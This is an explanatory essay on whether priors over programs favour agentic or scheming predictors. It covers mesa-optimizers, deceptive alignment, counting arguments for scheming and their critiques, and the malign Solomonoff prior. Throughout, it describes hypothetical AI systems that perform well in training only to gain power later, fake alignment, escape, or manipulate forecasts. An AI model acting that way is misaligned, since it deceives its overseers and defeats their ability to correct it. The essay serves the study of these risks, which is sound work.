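# How the choice of prior over programs changes how common agentic predictors are

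## Predictors, internal optimizers and what "how common" means

A predictor is a program or neural network that takes in data and outputs predictions, such as the next word of a text or the way out of a maze. Machine learning finds predictors by selection. Gradient descent, for example, adjusts a network's numerical weights step by step to lower its error on a set of training examples. It ends at one of many predictors that would have fit those examples equally well. Predictors that fit the examples equally well may still work quite differently inside and make different predictions on new data.

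Some of the predictors that fit the data may pursue goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists what might be inside a large language model that predicts text well: a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimizes its own prediction error, a deceptive agent that wants power, and several others. The share of good predictors that are agents depends on the *measure*, or *prior*, a rule that gives every predictor a weight before anyone looks at the data. A rule that gives more weight to short programs need not give the same share as one that gives more weight to fast programs.

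*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system whose core only predicts. Part of its safety argument depends on how many predictors within a "loss band", a group with similar training loss, are dangerous. The count uses the initialization distribution, from which the training procedure draws a network's starting weights. Under another distribution, the dangerous share of the same band could be larger or smaller.

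### Length, running time and circuit size

The *low-loss set* contains every predictor whose error on the training data is below a chosen bound. *towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post from a 2024 project on whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internals, builds a similar set from policies, which are programs that choose actions. The set is what remains after running every policy in every environment and discarding those that perform below a threshold. Any policy that performs well could have the same behaviour as a giant look-up table with one row for each sequence of observations, and that table would also pass the filter. The set therefore contains very different programs, and a measure has to distinguish them by something other than performance. The usual candidates are description length, running time and circuit size.

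A program's description length is the number of bits it takes to write the program for a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is universal, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. The program's running time is the number of steps the machine takes before it outputs an answer.

Circuit size is the number of logic gates needed to compute a function on inputs of a fixed size. A gate, such as AND, OR or NOT, computes one bit from one or two others. These circuits have no loops, so writing out every step of a program that repeats an instruction a million times gives a circuit with about a million copies of the gates for that instruction.

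A shorter program can take longer to run. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger uses "simplicity bias" for a preference for algorithms with short code and "speed bias" for a preference for algorithms that need little computation when they run. He stresses that a network can work something out again on every run instead of storing it in its weights. This takes computation but doesn't make the algorithm longer.

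### The agentic share

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the standard definition of an internal optimizer and introduced the name *mesa-optimizer* for it. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. A table that stores the right output for every input isn't one either, though it can compute the same function as a program that searches. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and they leave open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for the coherent objectives that worry them.

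An *agentic predictor* is an internal optimizer whose objective concerns the world, so that it selects its predictions for their effects. Write L for the low-loss set, A for the set of agentic predictors and μ for the measure. Then

agentic share = μ(A ∩ L) / μ(L)

which is the weight of the agentic predictors with low loss divided by the weight of everything with low loss. It is also a probability: draw a predictor at random according to μ, throw it back unless its loss is low, and the agentic share is the chance that the one you keep is agentic. Only relative weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles the numerator and the denominator alike.

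The formula has no value until μ is specified. Suppose that L has three members, one of which is agentic. Even with the data and programs fixed, the agentic share depends on the measure. It is 1/3 if all three have equal weight, 8/10 if the agentic predictor has eight times the weight of each of the others, and 1/17, or about 6%, if it has one eighth the weight of each.

Equal weights cannot serve as a neutral prior over programs of unlimited length. *towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that an infinite class of environments cannot have a uniform probability measure, and the same is true of programs. Anyone can pad a program with instructions that never run, so if L has one agentic and one non-agentic member, it has infinitely many of each. Giving every program the same weight therefore makes both groups' totals infinite if that weight is positive, and zero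 otherwise. Counting down a list doesn't give a unique agentic share either, because the result depends on the order. If the list alternates between agentic and other programs, the running share approaches one half, but if the same programs are rearranged so that nine others follow each agentic one, it approaches one tenth. Equal weighting is possible for a network with a fixed number of parameters, each stored to finite precision, but researchers dispute whether to count parameter settings or the functions they compute.

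The set A can itself depend on a measure. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directedness by behaviour, in small artificial worlds with a list of states and a list of actions. They consider two ways of drawing a policy at random. One draws uniformly from all policies. The other first draws a reward function and then takes a policy that is close to the best for that reward. The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio:

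G(π) = P(π | drawn by way of a reward) / P(π | drawn uniformly)

A value far above 1 means that pursuing some reward explains the policy much better than chance does. Classifiers were trained to tell the two sources apart in 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose actions that left the state unchanged. Defining A this way requires distributions over policies and rewards to say what is agentic, and then a further measure to say how common it is. The structural definition doesn't need those distributions, but it is vague, as its proponents acknowledge.

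Agent structure can also be a matter of degree. The 2024 post gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 for how much of this structure it has, meaning a world-model, a planning module and a representation of values. With such a score, the share becomes the average score over L, weighted by μ, which still can't be calculated until someone specifies μ.

### Search, goals, and prediction as a means

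The word "optimizer" often covers programs that a prior may treat very differently.

A predictor can use search without having a goal about the world. For example, a predictor given the map of a maze might try routes on the map, score each by whether it reaches the exit, and output one that does. Its objective concerns only the route it outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of wanting to search over ways to make stairs without making something that cares about stairs. According to the paper, this is difficult because powerful mesa-optimizers have an incentive to become agentic whatever their objective.

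Predicting agents is also different from being an agent. Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on the idea that a predictor can model other people's plans and deceptions, and even forecast the effects of its own outputs, without choosing any output to bring about those effects. This distinction can be hard to see when looking at a program's internals. A commenter on Paul Christiano's post *Open question* (2018) describes a circuit that simulates whatever program it receives as input. If that program is a simulated human, the circuit contains a goal-directed computation while it runs, although we wouldn't normally say that the circuit itself has the goal.

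An agentic predictor, by contrast, outputs what serves its goal. That goal may be prediction itself. Hubinger and colleagues' list from 2023 includes an agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy, which might give poor predictions at some steps to make later ones easier. The goal may also be something else that happens to produce good performance on the training task. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well in those mazes, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors.

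Another kind of agent predicts well only as a means to some other goal. Christiano uses the word "daemon" for roughly this sort of program. It makes good predictions, perhaps because it has worked out that only good predictors survive selection, and it may stop once conditions change. In the comments he distinguishes a *downstream* daemon, whose goal is something good predictions help bring about, such as its own survival, from an *upstream* daemon, whose goal is something that leads to good predictions on the training data. The agent that seeks red things is closer to the upstream kind.

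An agent that predicts well only as a means to another goal needs extra reasoning to conclude that predicting well serves that goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes when this conclusion would hold. The agent's goal must reach beyond the training episode, good performance must protect that goal from modification, and a chance to act on it must come soon enough to matter. For example, if an episode lasts ten minutes, the agent wants gold coins over the next six months, and its first chance to escape is a year away, it has no reason to perform well for the sake of that goal. The agent must also expect to gain more by waiting than by pursuing its goal immediately.

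The error bound partly determines how many agents of each sort get into the low-loss set. Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that an agent whose goal is not prediction must either lose some accuracy or predict well only to survive training. That seems right for a strict bound and varied data. With a loose bound or narrow data (mazes that all have red doors, say), agents whose goals happen to agree with the task also get into the set.

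Every agent that predicts as a means is an agentic predictor, and every agentic predictor is an internal optimizer. Under any measure, internal optimizers therefore have at least as large a share of the low-loss set as agentic predictors, which have at least as large a share as agents that predict as a means. Within these limits, a change of prior can affect the three shares differently. A prior on length may favour search, because one general procedure can replace a long list of answers. A prior on running time penalizes the time spent reasoning from an ulterior goal to a good prediction, and a predictor that merely searches does no such reasoning. So an argument that a prior favours internal optimizers does not by itself show whether it favours agents.

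### Four programs for 200 types of maze

A small example shows how to calculate with these definitions. The data are mazes of 200 types, each paired with its correct route, and four programs predict every route correctly. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Program | How it gets the route | Bits | Steps | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table T | looks it up | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
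| Rules R | applies a short rule for the maze type | 600 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Search S | searches for a path to the exit | 400 | 2^20 | 2^20 |
| Agent D | searches, starting from a goal of its own | 400 + d | 2^20 + 2^18 | 2^20 + 2^18 |

The table T stores a complete 50-bit answer for each maze type. R uses 3 bits and 10 gates per type, enough to pick out a simple rule such as "keep to the left wall", which solves any maze without loops. Both programs grow with the number of types. S instead uses 400 bits to describe a general method for finding paths, and it would stay the same length if there were 2,000 types. But it is slow, taking 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. The gate counts are for the circuit made by laying out each program as it stands, which for S and D means one gate per step. No one has looked for the smallest circuit with the same outputs.

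T and R are not internal optimizers. S is one, but its objective concerns only the route that it outputs. D is agentic, and it predicts as a means. If the low-loss set consisted of these four programs, the agentic share would be

μ(D) / (μ(T) + μ(R) + μ(S) + μ(D))

and the share of internal optimizers would have μ(S) + μ(D) on top.

D's 2^18 (262,144) extra steps make the run a quarter longer. They represent the reasoning from D's own goal to the conclusion that it should output the correct route. The assumption that this reasoning takes extra steps is fairly uncontroversial, and Hubinger says in his talk that a deceptive model needs at least a couple. The number used here is arbitrary.

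The number d is another matter, because researchers disagree even about its sign. It helps to split it up:

d = (bits for D's goal) − (bits for S's goal) + (bits for any extra machinery in D)

If D contains everything in S plus a goal, nothing is subtracted and d is positive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats agency as this kind of addition. It considers theories within a causal model of the world and counts an embedded agent as extra bits. Under the prior it uses, ten such bits cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. The paper also predicts a further penalty, because agentic additions would tend to worsen a theory's predictions on real data. That penalty doesn't apply to D, which is defined to fit the training data as well as S does.

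In Hubinger's talk, the agent's goal replaces the training goal. He splits a model into a world-model, an optimization procedure and an objective, and assumes the first two are essentially the same across the models he compares. An honest model then has to specify the training goal, or at least a pointer to it, which may take many bits, whereas a deceptive model needs only some simple long-term goal, such as gold coins, and derives the rest when it runs. On this account, d is negative whenever the training goal is complicated enough.

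*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Hubinger also co-wrote, treats prediction as an exception. Given a good model of the world, the goal "predict the data" is nearly as short as any goal could be, which would put d close to zero. But a predictor also has to specify how the world gives rise to the data it predicts, and a deceptive agent has to specify what in the world counts as success. The sign of d then depends on which specification is shorter, and nobody has measured either one.

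## Counting functions and counting programs

The simplest measure gives equal weight to every function that fits the data. A function is a complete list of outputs, one for each possible input, and doesn't specify how a program computes them. This measure is well defined when there are finitely many inputs and outputs, but it predicts neither agents nor generalization.

### Equal weight on every function

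Suppose there are N possible inputs, K possible outputs and m training examples. A function that fits must give the right output on the m examples but can give any output on the other N − m inputs, so K^(N − m) functions fit. On any input outside the training data, equally many of these functions give each of the K outputs, so the training data give no information about the output on that input.

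*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies this count to a neural network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit it perfectly. The proportion of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

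A rough upper bound can be calculated by hand. Let n be the number of unseen problems. At most 2^n sets contain at least half of these problems, and a random function gets every problem in a given one of these sets right with probability at most 19,999^(−n/2). The proportion of functions that get at least half of the unseen problems right is therefore below 2^n × 19,999^(−n/2), or roughly 10^(−185,000,000).

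Under this measure, an agent whose goal and planning fit into 100 megabytes is about as unlikely as a program that can add. A table of one of these functions takes up about 179 megabytes. There are about 2^1,429,000,000 functions that fit, but fewer than 2^800,000,000 programs shorter than 100 megabytes. All those programs together, including the agents, therefore compute less than one in 2^600,000,000 of the functions that fit.

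A measure on functions can't distinguish between programs that compute the same function, even if one contains an agent, another an enormous table, and a longer one both. The four maze programs T, R, S and D output the same 200 routes, so on those 200 maze types they are one function with one weight. The measure doesn't divide that weight between the table, the rules, the search and the agent.

### The counting argument for scheming

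Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* sets out an argument that looks like a count of this kind. A *schemer* is an agent that performs well in training only as a means to gaining power later. The argument has four steps:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the training episode, because performing well serves all of them.
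3. So there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the "strict" counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because training might actively favour non-schemers. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which scheming deserves substantial probability because there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer with high reward, unless there is some reason to think training would avoid them. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". He also thinks that some version of the counting argument underlies most other arguments for expecting schemers.

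Hubinger also counts models in a 2022 talk, using religious figures as labels. Christ stands for a model with the training goal built in, Martin Luther for one with a pointer to that goal, and Blaise Pascal for a deceptive one. Hubinger counts essentially one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals.

Getting from "more" to "more likely" takes a measure, and neither argument specifies one.

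### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they learn their training examples and fail on new ones. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. The reasoning therefore implies that there are "more" networks that overfit and that training should select one. In the addition example the imbalance is extremely large, yet networks trained on addition do generalize.

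The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, since they can represent more of the bad functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse if the starting weights and learning rate are scaled to suit the width.

Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on a separate test set. Many of these networks had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy, while the bad networks nearby all stayed below 53% (guessing would give 50%).

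So the number of functions of each kind is a very poor guide to where training ends up. That is a serious problem for step 4 if the argument counts functions. It doesn't by itself make scheming improbable, because that still depends on whatever other evidence there is. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but that estimate also depends on their claims about which networks training tends to produce, and their post only sketches those claims.

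### Counting programs instead

Hubinger replied that a count over functions is never sound, and that his own arguments had always been about programs or parameters. As an exercise, he asked readers to find the mistake in an argument about data points that lie on a line. The argument gives more weight to memorizing the points because there is only one way to implement a line, while a program that memorizes the points can behave in any way elsewhere. Hubinger identifies the mistake as the claim that there is only one way to implement a line. Many programs compute the same line, including every padded copy of the shortest one.

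The effect of the padding is easy to calculate exactly. Take all strings of n bits and give each the same weight, 2^−n. Suppose that the machine reads a string from the left, and that the program's own bits tell it where the program ends, so it ignores the rest. A program of L bits fixes the first L bits and leaves n − L bits free. It therefore appears in 2^(n − L) strings, and

share = 2^(n − L) / 2^n = 2^−L

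The total length n cancels out. Giving every padded string equal weight favors shorter programs, because each bit saved doubles a program's weight. In the maze example, the 400-bit search program gets 2^200 times the weight of the 600-bit rules. A uniform count over padded programs is therefore already a simplicity prior, and with strings of unlimited length it becomes the starting point for Solomonoff's prior.

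The addition problem now comes out differently. Consider programs that consist of c bits of instructions for looking up an answer, followed by a table of 100 million sums at about 14.3 bits each. To fit the training data, a table must have the right entries for the 992 training problems, which fixes about 14,200 bits. The other entries are free. The combined share of all the tables that fit is therefore

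2^−(c + 14,200)

even though there are 10^430,096,561 of them. Every extra bit of arbitrary behaviour doubles the number of tables and halves the share of each, so the total doesn't move. A program that really adds, with a length of A bits, has a share of 2^−A. It outweighs all the tables together as long as A is less than c + 14,200. Addition takes far fewer bits than that in any ordinary programming language, so this count predicts that the learner will generalize.

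Steven Byrnes applies the same idea to goals in a later comment on Belrose and Pope's post, where he calls the counting argument and the simplicity argument two sides of the same coin. The list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". The string "the goal is" is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program could stop there and use whatever bits come next as its goal.

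The algebra bears him out. Suppose a schemer consists of s bits of machinery and a goal of g bits, and that any g bits will do. There are 2^g such schemers, each with a share of 2^−(s + g), so their combined share is 2^−s. Suppose a non-schemer needs h bits of machinery and t bits to specify the training goal, for a share of 2^−(h + t). The schemers together outweigh the non-schemer if

s < h + t

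The number of possible goals no longer appears. If only one goal in a thousand leads to scheming, the left-hand side grows by about ten bits. Step 2 of the counting argument is now a claim about length, namely that a schemer saves the t bits a non-schemer spends on the training goal. Summing over all goals removes the bits for D's goal from the formula for d, the extra length of the agent D, and leaves D's extra machinery to compare with the bits for S's goal.

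The comparison with overfitting also breaks down here. A table needs about 14 bits for every training example, so more data makes it less and less likely compared with a program that adds. A schemer needs bits only once, for the reasoning that leads it to give the right answer, and no extra bits for each example. Under a count of padded programs, the argument for overfitting therefore fails, while whether the argument for scheming holds is an open question that depends on s, h and t.

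A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's post cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although astronomically many stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes.

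Byrnes answers that scheming was well beyond these agents. If a system understands its situation and can pretend to share the training goal, every goal is compatible with every training example. He grants that most programs can't deceive or plan far ahead, and that counting programs makes those abilities improbable. But the argument is about powerful systems, which have them by assumption. In the inequality above, any machinery that schemers and non-schemers share appears in both s and h and cancels, leaving only the schemer's extra reasoning.

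### Whether networks resemble padded programs

Belrose saw no reason why any of this should carry over to neural networks. The count of padded programs concerns Turing machines, idealized computers that can run programs of any length. Deep learning adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over Turing machines or circuits of various sizes.

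Hubinger conceded much of this. He said description length captures some important facts about how networks generalize but is "egregiously wrong" about others. He had used it because it is easy to reason with, and because any well-defined measure would show the mistake in counting functions. He would be happy to count settings of a network's parameters instead, but he didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it effectively. He also said he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks.

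In a network, spare parameters might act like padding. A weight that never affects the output can take any value, much like an unused bit, so a function that needs few of the weights could have many more settings than one that needs them all. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 different units has about 10^158 equivalent orderings. These reorderings mostly cancel when we compare functions in the same architecture. The duplicates from spare weights need not cancel, but nothing guarantees that they add up to a factor of two per bit of program length, so how strongly networks favour simple functions is an empirical question.

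Alex Turner, whose essay grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's post, thinks the counting arguments count the wrong things. A corrected argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming. This is much harder, because it depends on how many ways a network can implement a function as well as on what the function does. Until someone makes that estimate, Turner regards the counting arguments as roughly zero evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning on human feedback will produce schemers. He leaves aside systems that people deliberately train to be agents. A commenter who agreed that light fine-tuning probably wouldn't produce a schemer still put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%.

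Turner also doubted that Hubinger's talk had been about parameters, since many different parameter settings would implement the single "Christ" model. Hubinger answered that the talk was simplified. Asked at the time what he meant by "model space", he had said that he usually meant either the weights or the functions over all inputs, and that the two were "pretty close". They aren't close for this question, because in the addition example counting functions predicts overfitting, while counting padded programs predicts the opposite.

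Belrose wouldn't accept a uniform count over parameters either. Belrose thinks the correct calculation uses the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights, which requires no appeal to indifference. Similarly, Belrose argued that calling a preference for short programs "indifference" is misleading, because infinite strings of bits can't all have the same positive probability. Hubinger pointed out that the preference follows from making each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both are right. Fair coin tosses give every string of a given length the same probability, and this makes a short program much more likely than a long one.

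### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument for scheming depends on this principle and that the principle is false. They say it works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Its results also depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half.

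Bertrand's paradox is the classic illustration, and a May 2026 post on counting arguments in AI safety takes it as its main example. Draw a circle and, inside it, an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. Now draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how the chord is drawn:

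| What is chosen uniformly | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints on the circle | With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other falls on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| A point on a radius, with the chord at right angles to it | The point lies in the half nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, anywhere in the disc | The midpoint lies in a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

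Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely. In the dispute over scheming, those possibilities are functions, programs, parameter settings or goals, which correspond to the endpoints, radii and midpoints. The 2026 post compares counting goals to projecting a map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a kind of AI system may likewise look common or rare because of how someone has simplified a complicated space.

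A participant in the 2024 discussion suggests counting the quantities a trained network computes internally. A capable network may need many predictions about the distant future, but it needs only one quantity that tracks its reward almost perfectly. If its goal were picked at random from these quantities, the goal would probably concern some long-run outcome. This proposal is more definite than counting "ways" to be a schemer, but it still assumes that networks acquire goals by something like a random pick.

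Commenters on the 2026 post disagreed about how serious the paradox is. One argued that nearly every measure makes friendly goals rare unless someone builds specific information into it. The post's author replied that this is itself a counting argument about counting arguments, so it needs a measure over measures. The commenter then offered a more concrete case, considering every possible setting of an enormous network's weights, and argued that some settings would produce a superintelligence but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly.

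The author found this a more reasonable place to start but offered a comparison with biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Counting the possibilities leaves out which ones the selection process favours. The author still accepts that counts give some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how people actually train these systems. Belrose has raised the same worry with people who call the space of possible minds enormously broad, asking how anyone could have a non-arbitrary measure on it.

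Carlsmith defends his hazy argument as a way of reasoning under ignorance. Suppose that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems sensible to put a high probability on his having chosen a Chinese restaurant, and spreading probability evenly over the restaurants gives 1,000/1,101, or about 91%. Then you learn that Bob went golfing last week. The city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, so the same method would have predicted that he went to the cinema. Carlsmith doesn't think this wrong prediction should make you abandon your estimate about the restaurant.

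By the same reasoning, schemers can't be dismissed just because networks don't overfit. One would have to identify a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but simplicity might favour schemers. Carlsmith would welcome active evidence that training disfavours schemers, and says it would quickly outweigh any counting argument. He also points out that some arguments for scheming depend on the path that training takes, but the counting and simplicity arguments don't.

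The restaurant example is persuasive because restaurants are a sensible thing to count. Bob picks one restaurant, and most hold roughly similar numbers of people. Spreading probability evenly over cuisines instead would give Chinese only 1/3. For trained models, nobody knows what corresponds to a restaurant. Still, if we know only that one of 1,000 townspeople is a murderer, it is natural to suspect them all about equally, and Carlsmith fairly asks critics who reject indifference altogether to explain why.

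The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, proposes applying indifference only to the more fundamental variables. If one variable explains another, the initial probabilities for the second should come from those for the first. This would help the counting argument if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained everything it did. One could then be indifferent about goals without being indifferent about behaviour, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

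Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's rule and the goal slot. They argue that keeping goals separate from the means of achieving them is inefficient, because a system then has to retain knowledge that is useless for its current goal. They also argue that an internal objective may be a poor guide to what the whole system pursues. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. Carlsmith replies that goals clearly explain some behaviour. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will help.

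Huemer's rule may not help the counting argument even if some networks do have goal slots. The starting weights, the data and the training procedure explain which goal ends up in the slot, and they are more fundamental than the goal. Engineers choose the distribution of the starting weights, so nobody has to assume indifference over those weights.

### Any share is possible

If the low-loss set L contains at least one agentic predictor and at least one non-agentic predictor, the agentic share can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on the measure.

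*Proof.* Let a be an agentic member of L and b a non-agentic one, and set μ(a) = s and μ(b) = 1 − s, with zero weight on everything else. Then the agentic share is μ(A ∩ L) / μ(L) = s / (s + 1 − s) = s.

Requiring every program to have positive weight doesn't change this result. Programs can be put in a list, so one can divide a total weight of s among the agentic members of L, however many there are, and 1 − s among the rest. Programs outside L don't enter the formula, so they can have any positive weights with a finite sum.

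These measures are contrived because they use the answer to set the weights. But during the dispute, one defender of the counting argument said that AI systems end up caring about the wrong things under every measure that seems reasonable. That can be true only if a great many measures are unreasonable, and excluding them needs a justification.

The best justification for a measure would be that it describes how the predictor was actually chosen. If someone draws weights from a known distribution and keeps the first network with low loss, the agentic share of low-loss networks under that distribution is the probability of getting an agent, and no principle of indifference is needed. Gradient descent doesn't choose networks this way, so for trained networks the distribution is at best an approximation that has to be tested.

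Researchers also have some reason to trust a measure if it predicts what they already observe. Hubinger says that the most basic thing a measure for neural networks should get right is that they generalize. This rules out equal weight on functions, but it doesn't settle how common agents are. Suppose the maze programs S and D output the same route on every maze anyone has tried. Moving weight from S to D then changes the agentic share without changing any prediction about those mazes. To choose between the two measures, researchers would have to look at how trained networks compute their outputs, or find a maze where S and D disagree.

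## Description-length priors

The count of padded programs gave a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. Ray Solomonoff based a general method of prediction on this rule in the 1960s, and researchers call the resulting prior the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. For a universal machine U and a string of bits x, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula

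M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The machine's language doesn't allow one program to be the opening part of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x).

Suppose only two programs reproduce x, one of 10 bits and one of 13. If the shorter one outputs a 1 next and the longer one a 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/9. New data rule out the programs that predict them wrongly and leave the relative weights of the others unchanged. The low-loss set therefore contains every program that has reproduced the data so far, and if two of these programs never disagree, data never change the odds between them.

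*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents the prior in another form, as a weighted average over a numbered list of probabilistic predictors. Predictor i has weight 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that outputs i. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction* that such an average never does much worse than any predictor on its list. If loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened, the average's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most K(i) bits, however long the data.

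No computer can calculate these predictions exactly. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

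Running time doesn't appear in any of these formulas. A program that repeats a step 10^100 times may be shorter than one that repeats it some arbitrary 30-digit number of times, because writing out the 30 digits takes about 100 bits. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* applies this to predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Xu thinks simulating the universe might well give the shortest program, since its starting state may be much simpler than the present state of the Earth. Having to simulate billions of years before the first keystroke doesn't make the program longer.

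### Search as compression

Hubinger and colleagues argue that selecting for short programs favours search. A program that searches is a compressed version of the policy it carries out, because its code only has to describe how to find the answers. It can also determine which features of its surroundings matter while it runs, so its code can contain less information about them.

The maze programs show when this saves bits. The table T needs 50 bits per type of maze, the rules R need 3 bits per type, and the search program S needs 400 bits in total.

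| Types of maze | T | R | S | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 15 | 400 | R |
| 133 | 6,650 | 399 | 400 | R |
| 134 | 6,700 | 402 | 400 | S |
| 200 | 10,000 | 600 | 400 | S |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 | 400 | S |

R has twice the weight of S with 133 types, but S has four times the weight of R with 134. Each further type multiplies this ratio by eight, so S has 2^200 times the weight of R at 200 types.

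Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on a single maze could be enough to produce a general maze solver if the maze were long and complicated. If its route took more than 400 left-or-right turns, at one bit each, a 400-bit program that solves any maze would be shorter than the route itself, so selecting for short programs could produce the general solver.

They also offer a toy model of why varied data favour search. Suppose a training process has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It spends f(x) bits on building a program that can apply x bits of search to any case it meets. It spends the rest on tuning the program for N cases, each of which needs a completely different policy. The optimization applied to each case is then

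(P − f(x)) / N + x

The tuning is divided among all N cases, while the search applies in full to each. If f is smooth and each additional bit of search takes more bits to build than the last, setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so it is worth adding search until the next bit takes N bits to build. In practice, the computing power available at runtime limits x, but the universal prior has no such limit.

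Search has no advantage on some tasks. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and random noise has no structure for a search to exploit. Search may have an advantage on data produced by people, though. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a program able to reason about people's plans could reuse the same machinery to make its own plans, in which case search would add few bits to the program's length.

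Compression raises the share of internal optimizers, but it helps the agent D as much as it helps S. With 200 types of maze, S and D together have almost all the weight, and the agentic share is about

1 / (1 + 2^d)

where d is the number of extra bits in D. Adding more types of maze doesn't change this.

### A universe inside a program

In 2016 Paul Christiano described another way for agents to gain weight under the universal prior. Suppose someone feeds the bits from a camera into a predictor based on this prior and uses its forecasts to make important decisions. One program that reproduces the bits simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws until intelligent life evolves, then outputs whatever happens at a particular place there.

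The inhabitants of that universe might guess that someone is using the universal prior. They could arrange for the place to show the same bits as our camera. Once their program had enough weight, they could change a few bits at a crucial moment to influence our decisions. People on both sides of the debate call a prior with this property *malign*. The program counts as agentic because its inhabitants choose the output for its effects, even though its code contains little more than the laws of a universe.

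Whether the inhabitants succeed depends on a comparison of bits. Let

- w be the bits for the laws and starting state of our universe,
- c be the bits for finding the camera in it and decoding the signal,
- v be the bits for the other universe and the place its output comes from, and
- a be the bits for the inhabitants' decision to try, so that one such civilization in 2^a makes it.

The direct program takes w + c bits. For scale, the observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre already takes about 268 bits.

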